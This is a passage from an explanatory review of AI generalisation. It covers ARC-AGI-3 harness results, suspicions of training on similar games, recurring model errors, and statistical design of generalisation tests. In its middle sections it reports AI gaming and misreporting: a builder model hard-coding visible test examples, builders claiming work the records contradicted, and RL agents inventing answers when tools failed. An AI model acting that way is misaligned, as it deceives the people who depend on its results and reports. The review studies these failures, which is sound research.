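More reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. A possible explanation is that the model spent much of the extra effort in the Standard harness rediscovering what it had already worked out. The figure for no reasoning comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which also reports that, where both set-ups solved a game, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. A model with its reasoning turned off may still work things out in its replies, so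 this figure doesn't show that Astra can play without thinking.

The two scores usually compared, 62.7% and 99.9%, also differ in reasoning effort, which was maximum for the first and high for the second. At the same effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. These differences are much larger than those Liu and Han found between harnesses on programming tasks. A programming agent can recover much of what it has forgotten by rereading the files, whereas in a game without instructions, the agent's only record of the rules is what it has learned by playing.

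### Which kinds of help are fair?

The foundation at first refused to count any score that depended on a special harness. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35 it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

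The harness helped Opus 4.6 on TR87 but not on BP35. Neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so these two results can't show whether the harness works better on familiar games. The games also differ in difficulty, as six of 12 people completed TR87 but only two of 14 completed BP35. With the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87, which shows that it could read the grid and send valid moves, so an inability to do either can't explain its score of zero without the harness.

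After OpenAI published its results, Chollet set out a different rule, according to The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if the developer had not created them for ARC-AGI-3 and all users of its API (the interface through which outside software uses a company's model) could turn them on. He said that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but that this was acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. In September the foundation published Astra's results with both harnesses.

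This rule permits retained reasoning and compaction but not Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues built for the games. Schema makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99% on the public games with Schema. The foundation has not verified this result, which includes second attempts. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it too, and the better score counted.

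Scores on the public games are also easy to inflate. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. But Schema's result suggests that models which did very badly in the basic set-up already had much of the reasoning ability the games require, but lacked a reliable way to organise it. Astra seems to have organised some of its reasoning without outside help, since ARC Prize found that it wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

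Chollet's distinction also leaves a gap, because it covers the software around a model but not the model's training. A model trained on thousands of imitation ARC games would need no special harness, so its score would count. *ARC-AGI-3* describes such training as a form of overfitting that the official scores should exclude, but the foundation can't inspect what companies train on.

### New games in a familiar genre

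The private games are new to every model, but they share the grid, colours, controls and level structure of the public ones, and the same studio designed them all. Practice on similar games could therefore teach a model what to try first in a new game, such as testing each key or looking for a tutorial in the first level.

Teams in ARC Prize's competition can design and train their entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the winning entries must run without access to a company's model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. In a July announcement about an earlier stage, ARC Prize described that team's entry as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. If the final entry was similar, a small model prepared for this kind of game can do well on private games, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar environments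 in general. The competition's scores aren't directly comparable with those of frontier models, which are tested on different private games.

The foundation's 2025 preview competition, which used three hidden games, had already given a hint of this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner, also from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the picture. The system mostly searched for a winning sequence of moves and had none of a frontier model's general knowledge.

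The frontier models' developers have not said whether they trained on similar games. Opus 5 drew suspicion because its score was about 20 times that of Opus 4.8 and Anthropic developed it after the games became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have used examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to explore, plan and infer rules in such puzzles. It notes that Anthropic has not explained the improvement and that the timing does not show the company trained the model this way.

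### A second private benchmark

If a model has become better at unfamiliar games in general, it should also do better on another designer's games that the model's developer could not have targeted. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, tests this. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

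In one ARC-AGI-3 game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, but that Witness could not identify which data Anthropic had used.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and a lower score on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones.

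Kamradt's objection to relying on the unusual game is strong. We can't distinguish a real weakness from ordinary variation between attempts using a single game, and we would need to know how often each model played it. It is also hard to judge how much smaller the overall gain was, because The Decoder's account does not give the number of games in Witness, the scores on the two games or Opus 4.8's total.

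Even with those numbers, we couldn't compare the two gains directly. On ARC-AGI-3, halving the number of actions quadruples the score on a level until the AI reaches the human baseline, so a moderate improvement in play can raise the score a lot. Opus 4.8 also started at only 1.5%. If it started much higher on Witness, the same improvement in skill would have produced a smaller relative gain there. We would therefore expect a smaller gain on Witness if Anthropic had trained the model on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but we might also see one if it hadn't.

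Other private tests have much the same limits. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a model must choose the best next move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it, but the test is otherwise very similar to Epoch AI's public set of chess puzzles. If a model improved much more on the chess puzzles than on the secret game, there would be some reason to suspect targeted training. But choosing one move doesn't require a model to explore or discover a goal, so the test doesn't measure whether those skills have improved.

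Opus 5 was also the first model to finish a homemade text adventure, which is less like the ARC games because it consists of words. This success can't be credited to the new model alone. The game's creator, derekjames, says in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that he had adjusted the harness the night before, and Fable 5 had already solved the main puzzle, a rotating room, in two of three attempts.

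### What ARC Prize, OpenAI and the critics conclude

The foundation considers the improvement real. The Decoder reports that the foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Kamradt says that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and had become more efficient at learning how unfamiliar environments work. The foundation still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models. Fable 5.2 led on that harness in December, although GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score with its own adapter.

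OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because the settings, harness and prompt also affect the result. It recommends testing models with the settings customers use. On its launch page, OpenAI says Astra has reached the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 can measure.

The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in about two months, and the change of harness can't explain it.

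The higher Astra score is the more useful one for deciding whether to use the model, since customers can turn on the same settings. Comparing Astra with another company's model requires the lower score, or scores for both models with each company's best general settings. Neither score shows whether Astra learned to handle unfamiliar environments or practised on this kind of game.

The results rule out some pessimistic readings of the March scores. Frontier models can now infer the rules and goal of a game they have never played, often in fewer moves than most of the people who completed it. The small agents trained in WebShop or BabyAI could do far less in a new environment. But nobody has published a test of whether the same frontier models improved as much in environments that look nothing like a coloured grid, such as an unfamiliar shop or laboratory simulator.

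The foundation now considers inventing new ideas a larger gap for models than applying known ones. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

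## What errors recur when a task is unfamiliar?

A low score on an unfamiliar task does not show how the model failed. Models make mistakes when the names and numbers in a problem are changed, lose accuracy on longer problems and, as agents, lose track of what they have already done. They also make five other errors, each of which has an obvious explanation and at least one competing explanation.

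### Answering the familiar problem instead

In a classic puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once mature, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. If the first pair is permanently infertile, there is only ever one pair. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave this version to a reasoning model, which treated the rabbits as only "temporarily" infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway.

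Their test has 84 altered competition problems and 80 altered puzzles, all based on ten classics. Each model attempted each item 16 times. Four of the models can answer with their reasoning mode on or off, which gives the cleanest comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and then with reasoning:

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
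| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 → 37.2 | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 → 38.0 | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 → 65.6 | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 → 52.8 | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 |

Accuracy was lower with reasoning in all 12 comparisons, although several of the differences are within the margin of error.

Misreading doesn't explain the largest drops on the puzzles. A language model judged from the first 15 paragraphs of each response whether the tested model had understood the altered condition. Qwen3-32B had understood it in 96% of its attempts with reasoning and 84% without, so with reasoning it recognised the condition more often but also overrode it more often.

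The altered AIME problems weren't harder than the originals. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Longer reasoning helped with the originals, but on the altered problems it gave the model more opportunity to revert to a familiar solution. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs that resembled the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

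Models probably give the standard solution to an altered version of a famous problem because the original and its solution appear many times in training, while the altered version appears rarely or never. Alternatively, the model may assume the user has made a mistake. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about when two cars driving away from each other will meet. The answer is never, but a helpful person might suspect a slip and work out when the cars would meet if they drove towards each other.

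Yan and colleagues tested models on 158 pairs of simple Chinese problems, each an original and a version with a crucial change. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered versions, and OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% and 29.9%. When the prompt guaranteed that the question was correct and asked for a literal reading, o1 rose to 41.0% on the altered versions, but the average gain across all models was only 5 points. A similar hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems to at most 42.7%. Models' assumption that the question contains a typing error therefore explains some of their mistakes, but not most of them.

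The average drop of 52 points between original and altered problems arises partly because the researchers chose only originals that leading models could already solve. Their results also give less reason to think that reasoning causes the error. Turning reasoning on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the altered problems by less than 2 points and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by about 2. Models with and without reasoning make this error, and reasoning makes it much worse only in some.

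### Failing to apply rules supplied in the prompt

A real task may come with pages of unfamiliar rules, whereas an altered puzzle changes one condition. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on unfamiliar material with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents, all written by experts. The documents contain information that models are unlikely to have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country, altered scientific definitions or the manual for a new product. Each prompt contains everything needed for the task and averages 10,400 tokens.

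In one task, the model has to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material using the commands in a manual. The user demands a command that would bypass the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the manual's compulsory command for requesting airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

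The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation were hardest, with about 12% solved. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

Dou and colleagues attribute most failures to models ignoring or misapplying the documents. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant information in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%, and many failures showed both. Knowledge from training may interfere, as it does with altered puzzles. If so, models should do worse on documents that contradict real facts than on equally difficult ones about an invented world.

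The low score could instead reflect how the tasks are marked. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. *ContextGuard* (2026), which tries to improve models' performance on the benchmark, reports that tasks have 16.6 criteria on average and up to 114. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve a task of average length only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% therefore doesn't mean that it failed to learn three-quarters of the rules. We can't calculate the share of criteria it met from this score, though, because real mistakes tend to cluster.

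Format errors also appeared in 35% of GPT-5.1's failures, and some of those answers may have reflected a good understanding of the documents. GPT-5.1 itself graded the answers. Annotators agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time, but even a few per cent of wrong grades matter when the best score is so low.

Hidden requirements are a less likely explanation. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its documents. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models retrieve, reorganise or check information, and found only limited gains over giving a model the full text. Finding the right passage therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than using all the relevant rules together.

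### Fitting the visible examples

A model can also follow its examples too closely. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other agents. In one task, the new agent had to translate scientific PDFs and produce a viewer that showed the original and the translation side by side. The builder received written requirements and two example cases, and could submit up to ten versions of the agent for feedback on those examples. The finished agent was then tested on six hidden cases.

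Five models each attempted ten tasks that required building an agent. In 11 of the 50 runs, the model ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the finished agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of those 11 runs, the model had written the two examples directly into its code.

Many of the agents failed to run properly, so overfitting, the obvious cause, may not be the only one. Of 270 traced hidden-case executions, 157 (58%) scored zero because they failed a basic validity check, nearly always after a crash or a timeout. These figures also include the weaker builders, so they don't show how much of the 9.9 came from failed executions.

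Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash build all ten agents again, with more time for each case. The agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, where a third of the executions gave no valid result. If those executions had scored as well as the others, the hidden-case average would have been about 47. On that assumption, failed executions would explain about 16 points of the 39-point gap, and other causes would explain the remaining 23.

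The two causes overlap. An agent that handles two documents and crashes on the third may do so because its builder tested it only on the first two. The hidden cases also cover requirements that the examples leave out, so this is not a generalisation gap between equally difficult items.

The comparison is fairer in the study's five optimisation tasks, where the builder improves a working agent and the examples and hidden cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the hidden cases. On PinchBench, a set of office tasks, two DeepSeek models wrote instructions for the categories they could see and used keywords to choose between them. Their agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the examples but lost about 15 points each on the hidden cases.

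Luck may explain part of the difference, because the benchmark keeps whichever version scores best on the examples, and some tasks have only ten examples. But the researchers found code or instructions tailored to the examples in 14 of the 25 optimisation runs, so luck can't explain all of it.

More examples didn't solve the problem. In a smaller experiment with two of the commissions, providing two examples instead of none raised the hidden-case score from 0 to 34.3 for PDF translation and from 4.2 to 33.5 for making presentations. With four examples, the scores were 33.2 and 15.2. Each score is an average of only three builds, and repeated builds varied greatly, so the fall for presentations may be due to chance.

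### Keeping a plan that no longer works

Some tasks change while an agent is working on them. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each agent received data from earlier seasons, wrote a program to predict results and had to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays. After each matchday, it received the results and could revise its program.

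The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for the share of one's money to stake:

$$f = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of winning and $r$ is the profit for each pound staked. If $r = 1$ and $p = 0.55$, the rule recommends staking 10% of the agent's money. If the true chance is only 50%, the same stake slowly loses money, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original sum. The rule therefore works only if the agent's estimates are good.

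Each model played the season five times. The last column shows its score on experts' criteria for a sophisticated betting strategy. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9 | +34.1 | −32.9 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2 | +21.5 | −44.7 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6 | −14.3 | −100 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0 | +33.7 | −100 | 8.8 |
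| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6 | −77.7 | −100 | 12.7 |

Luton Town, one of three newly promoted teams, had not played in the Premier League in the seasons covered by the data. In one GLM-5 run, the agent recognised that its apparent advantage on Luton's matches came from this lack of data and stopped betting on them. But it kept betting freely on the other two promoted teams, whose data had similar weaknesses. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of dealing with promoted teams.

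Agents that fully adapted during the season lost an average of 11.1%, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. This doesn't prove that adapting helped, because the fully adaptive runs that Grady and colleagues name came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and an 11.1% loss is no better than those two models' ordinary averages. The evidence on how often agents failed to adapt is inconsistent. The paper states that most runs never updated their prediction model, but its count of errors lists only seven of 25 runs.

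The researchers suspect that models get little practice at revising a strategy because they learn mainly from tasks with fixed rules. But the agents may sometimes have stuck to a strategy because they were following instructions. To stop them from using remembered match results, the researchers ordered them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them from betting if they didn't. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its program's prediction was implausible but followed it anyway, reasoning that this was the approach it was using.

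A small loss in a betting market is a poor measure of an agent's ability. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who knew no more than the market would lose about 5p of every pound staked. GPT-5.4's average loss is what such a bettor would expect after staking a total of about one and a half times the starting sum over the season. All five runs also covered the same matches, and GPT-5.4's results ranged from a gain of 34% to a loss of 33%, so the difference between it and Opus 4.6 could easily be luck.

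The large losses are more informative, because an agent that realised it had no advantage could have kept nearly all its money by betting pennies. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets for this reason. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy, which the bookmaker's margin can't explain. Kimi K2.5 failed to carry out its plan, rather than failing to revise it. It wrote a correct function for the Kelly stake but never used it, and in one run it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

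Luck affects the strategy score less than the return, but the score measures how closely an agent's methods match the experts' recommendations. Researchers could measure adaptation directly by changing the conditions halfway through a simulated season and comparing the agent's bets with those in an unchanged season.

### Answering without any sign of doubt

A model that doesn't know an answer should admit it. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked models about current events from 2023, before their training ended, and from August to December 2025, after it ended. They compared ordinary instruction-trained models with reasoning models produced by SFT, RL or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs.

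The ordinary models declined to answer 24.5% of the 2025 questions, got 5.2% right and got about 70% wrong. The RL models declined 16.7%, got 3.8% right and got about 80% wrong. The distilled models declined only 8.2%. The SFT models declined 77.4% of the 2025 questions, but they also declined 73.6% of the 2023 questions and 83% of a set of ordinary moral questions, so their refusals were not a sign that they recognised what they didn't know.

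RL on problems with checkable answers is a likely reason for the drop in refusals. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". The agents that Lv and colleagues trained with RL made up answers when a tool they needed failed, probably for the same reason.

However, the test may not measure the effect of the cutoff well. The ordinary models answered only 6.3% of the 2023 questions correctly, barely more than for 2025. The models may have known little about the 2023 events despite training on data from after they happened, or the marking, which required an exact match with the reference, may have rejected correct answers. Either way, a question's date is a poor guide to whether the model knew the answer.

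These questions also test for missing knowledge, which is different from failed reasoning. A model cannot work out by reasoning who won an election held after its training ended, so it should decline to answer or look it up. An altered puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so declining would be a mistake. A model may be good at recognising one kind of difficulty and bad at recognising the other.

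A problem whose text shows that it has no solution is a better test of doubt about reasoning. Yan and colleagues included 32 such problems in their altered set. In one, the model must find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance. Many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of the 32 as unsolvable.

Larger models can also be overconfident about their work. Wang and colleagues compared builders' final reports with records of what the builders had done. In nine of 61 reports, the builder claimed to have completed something, but the records contradicted the claim. None of the reports in which a builder admitted partial failure had this problem.

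### Which errors remain in newer models?

Overfitting to visible examples remains common and has the most recent evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 when creating new agents (13.7 against 5.8) but lower when extending existing ones (23.9 against 31.6). Their results don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that frontier models have become much better at learning rules and changing plans that fail, at least in games. But in those games an agent can test an idea with a single move, whereas CL-bench supplies long documents and KellyBench gives noisy results over a whole season. On CL-bench, Dou and colleagues found no steady improvement between versions: GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than GPT-5.1. The newest models in the KellyBench results are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

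The evidence for the other two errors comes from older or smaller models. Jang and colleagues tested models available by spring 2025, as did Yan and colleagues, and Kini and colleagues tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters. We can't assume that the frontier models of late 2026 override altered conditions or guess at unknown answers as often. Testing them on altered puzzles would require new puzzles, because both 2025 collections are public.

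## How should a test of generalisation be designed and read?

A test with new items can still be a poor one if the items are harder than the old ones, the marking rejects correct answers, or the sample is too small to detect a gap. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores, and only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on papers that two of them had read.

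An invented test of the shopping agent can show how to avoid these problems.

### State the claim and change one thing

A testable claim specifies the training, the change and the measure of success. For example, "An agent trained by RL in one online shop still buys the right product when the page layout changes." The products, the wording of the orders, the available actions and the number of pages to visit stay the same.

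Researchers should also write down the main comparison before they run the test, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which gave models flawed items and a valid version of each, specified 28 of its 40 statistical tests in advance and labelled the rest exploratory.

### Establish what is familiar and what is new

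The agent's training records should show that it practised in the old layout and never in the new one. None of the test orders should have appeared in training in either layout.

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the new items, including semantic duplicates. For a closed model, they have to rely on recent or private items. They also need evidence that the original items resemble the training data. If the original items are as unfamiliar as the new ones, a small gap in scores doesn't show that the model can apply a skill from familiar cases to new ones.

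### Build pairs that are solvable and equally hard

Each matched pair consists of the same order placed in both layouts. A script that completes the purchase in each layout proves that the order is possible and counts the clicks it takes. But a script can't show that a button is hard to find, so people should try the orders too. They should be new to both layouts, and nobody should see the same order twice. They should also get the same instructions as the agent, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people often receive practice trials in comparisons where models receive none.

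Human difficulty is an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US standards agency, estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 frontier models and found only a weak relation to the question writers' difficulty ratings. Testing a model that has trained in neither layout is a useful extra check.

Someone also has to inspect the items. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, made matched templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They generated 20 problems from each template and reviewed by hand every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. They reworded one question about how much more likely one dice result was than another, because both a ratio and a difference were reasonable answers. A sample of the successes is also worth checking,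 because reviewing only the failures can miss an item whose answer key contains the same mistake the model makes.

### Keep the conditions the same and repeat the runs

Both versions of an order need the same tools, harness, reasoning effort and token limit. If the harness may affect the gap, researchers can run the crossed model-by-harness test.

Using the same token limit for both versions can be unfair. If the new layout produces longer pages, the agent has less room left for reasoning. Researchers should therefore count the attempts that reach the limit and rerun them with a higher one. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded one small model because it exceeded its own limit of 4,096 tokens in 54% of cases, and another because it returned almost nothing in 95% of cases. Neither model's scores would have been a good measure of mathematical ability in different languages.

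*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends adjusting prompts and settings on items that are not in the final test. In a test of generalisation, researchers should also avoid adjusting the prompt only on the old layout, because a prompt that suits that layout better would itself create a gap in scores between the old and new layouts. The guidance also recommends recording which company's servers ran the model, since providers can offer the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

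Repeating the runs shows how much the results vary when nothing in the test changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one group and 8 of the same 18 in a retest, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them. A single failure on a new item may therefore come from this variation and not from the item's novelty.

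### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the agent attempts 200 orders once in each layout:

| | New layout: right | New layout: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old layout: right | 130 | 34 |
| Old layout: wrong | 10 | 26 |

It gets 164 orders right in the old layout (82%) and 140 in the new one (70%), so the gap is 12 percentage points.

How much might this figure change with a different sample of 200 orders? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference in score on each question. An order that the agent got right only in the old layout has a difference of +1, one it got right only in the new layout has −1, and all the others have 0. The average difference is $(34-10)/200 = 0.12$. The variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average:

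$$\frac{34+10}{200} - 0.12^2 = 0.2056$$

The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of pairs:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2056}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 5.7 to 18.3 points.

If we ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 orders, we would add their variances:

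$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

With a separate set of orders for each layout, the interval would be wider, from about 3.7 to 20.3 points, and the researchers would need almost 350 orders in each layout to match the precision of pairing. Pairing helps because an order that is difficult in one layout tends to be difficult in the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

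McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the result. It uses only the 44 orders on which the outcomes differ, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates with a smaller example. If the layout made no difference, the outcomes for each of these orders would be equally likely to differ in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 would then occur about four times in 10,000.

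The calculation has to include the other ten orders, which the agent got right only in the new layout. If the researchers looked only at the 164 orders the agent got right in the old layout, accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to 79%, a drop of 21 points instead of 12. Studies that select original problems because a model has already solved them exaggerate the drop in this way.

### When 200 pairs are worth fewer

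The calculation assumes that the 200 orders are independent. If researchers generated them from 20 templates, with ten orders each, they may really have about as much information as a much smaller test. When groups contain $m$ pairs and the differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.3$, the standard error almost doubles and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 24.1 points, so the same data would no longer rule out a gap of zero. Miller found a similar effect in real results on MGSM, where each question appears in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each question as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

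Researchers can estimate before a test whether it will be large enough to detect a gap of a given size. If results vary as much as those in the example, a test with 200 independent pairs would detect a true gap of about 9 points 80% of the time. A test would need nearly 700 pairs to detect a true gap of 5 points as often.

Running each item several times also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 questions could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. More attempts reduce the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more consistent is no substitute, because the model may then behave differently.

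### What if the new versions are slightly harder?

If a separate check with people who know neither layout shows that the new versions are inherently 4 points harder, the best estimate of the gap due to unfamiliarity is $12-4=8$ points. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination, needs a similar correction, because a slightly harder comparison set makes a model's score on the original benchmark look inflated.

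The correction has its own uncertainty, which we have to add. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the new standard error in percentage points is

$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difficulty check. If $s$ is 2 points, the interval runs from 0.6 to 15.4. If it is 3 points, the interval runs from −0.6 to 16.6 and includes zero. A rough check of difficulty can therefore leave a seemingly clear result in doubt. If people's results differed between layouts on a fifth of the orders, getting $s$ down to 2 points would take at least 500 pairs of human attempts.

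Even a precise correction relies on the assumption that a layout which lowers people's scores by 4 points would also lower the agent's by 4 points if it were equally new to both. This assumption is more plausible if people and the agent have similar accuracy and make similar mistakes. Removing the difference in difficulty before the test is better than subtracting it afterwards.

### Report each kind of change separately

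An average gap of 12 points could combine a 2-point gap when buttons move with a 22-point gap when they are renamed, so each kind of change needs its own set of pairs and its own interval.

More comparisons also mean more false positives. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant even if there are no real differences. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared models on original and rephrased mathematics problems. o1-mini scored 4.0 points lower on the rephrased ones, with an uncertainty of 3.6 points. The drop was significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for testing 12 models.

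Out-of-distribution sets are often smaller than in-distribution sets, which makes it easy to misread a non-significant result. *SLIC* (2026), a study of small models that optimise electronic circuits, used 840 in-distribution tasks and 240 out-of-distribution ones. One part of its method produced a statistically significant improvement on the larger set but not, after correction, on the smaller one. The improvement may still have generalised, because if results are equally variable on both sets, the uncertainty is nearly twice as large with 240 tasks as with 840. To check whether the improvement differs between the sets, researchers need to test that difference directly.

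### Did training cause the gap?

A gap after training may have existed before it. Suppose the shopping agent scored 40% in the old layout and 34% in the new one before RL, and 82% and 70% afterwards. A difference-in-differences calculation compares the two changes, where $N$ is accuracy in the new layout, $F$ is accuracy in the familiar one, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training:

$$(N_1-N_0)-(F_1-F_0) = (70-34)-(82-40) = -6$$

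Training raised the agent's score by 42 points in the old layout and 36 in the new one. The transfer ratio is $36/42$, or 0.86, so most of the gain carried over. Of the final 12-point gap between the layouts, 6 points existed before training and the other 6 came from the smaller gain in the new layout.

The method assumes that the two scores would have changed by the same amount if both layouts had been equally familiar, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to measure memorisation in Pythia, a family of open models with known training data. The researchers measured how much a model's ability to predict certain texts changed after training on them, then subtracted the change on texts it never trained on to remove the effect of general improvement. They found memorisation was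 stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

The untrained baseline can be misleading if the model doesn't know what kind of answer the test requires. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The fine-tuned models scored 27 points higher on average, but the gap became small once the researchers adapted the models to the test task. A fairer baseline for the shopping agent would be a copy that had practised the required action format on unrelated tasks for the same number of steps.

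A crossed training design controls for differences in difficulty more directly. Researchers divide the layouts into sets A and B, train one copy of the agent on A and another on B, then test both copies on both sets. Every layout is familiar to one copy and new to the other, so an unusually hard layout can't create the gap between scores on familiar and new layouts.

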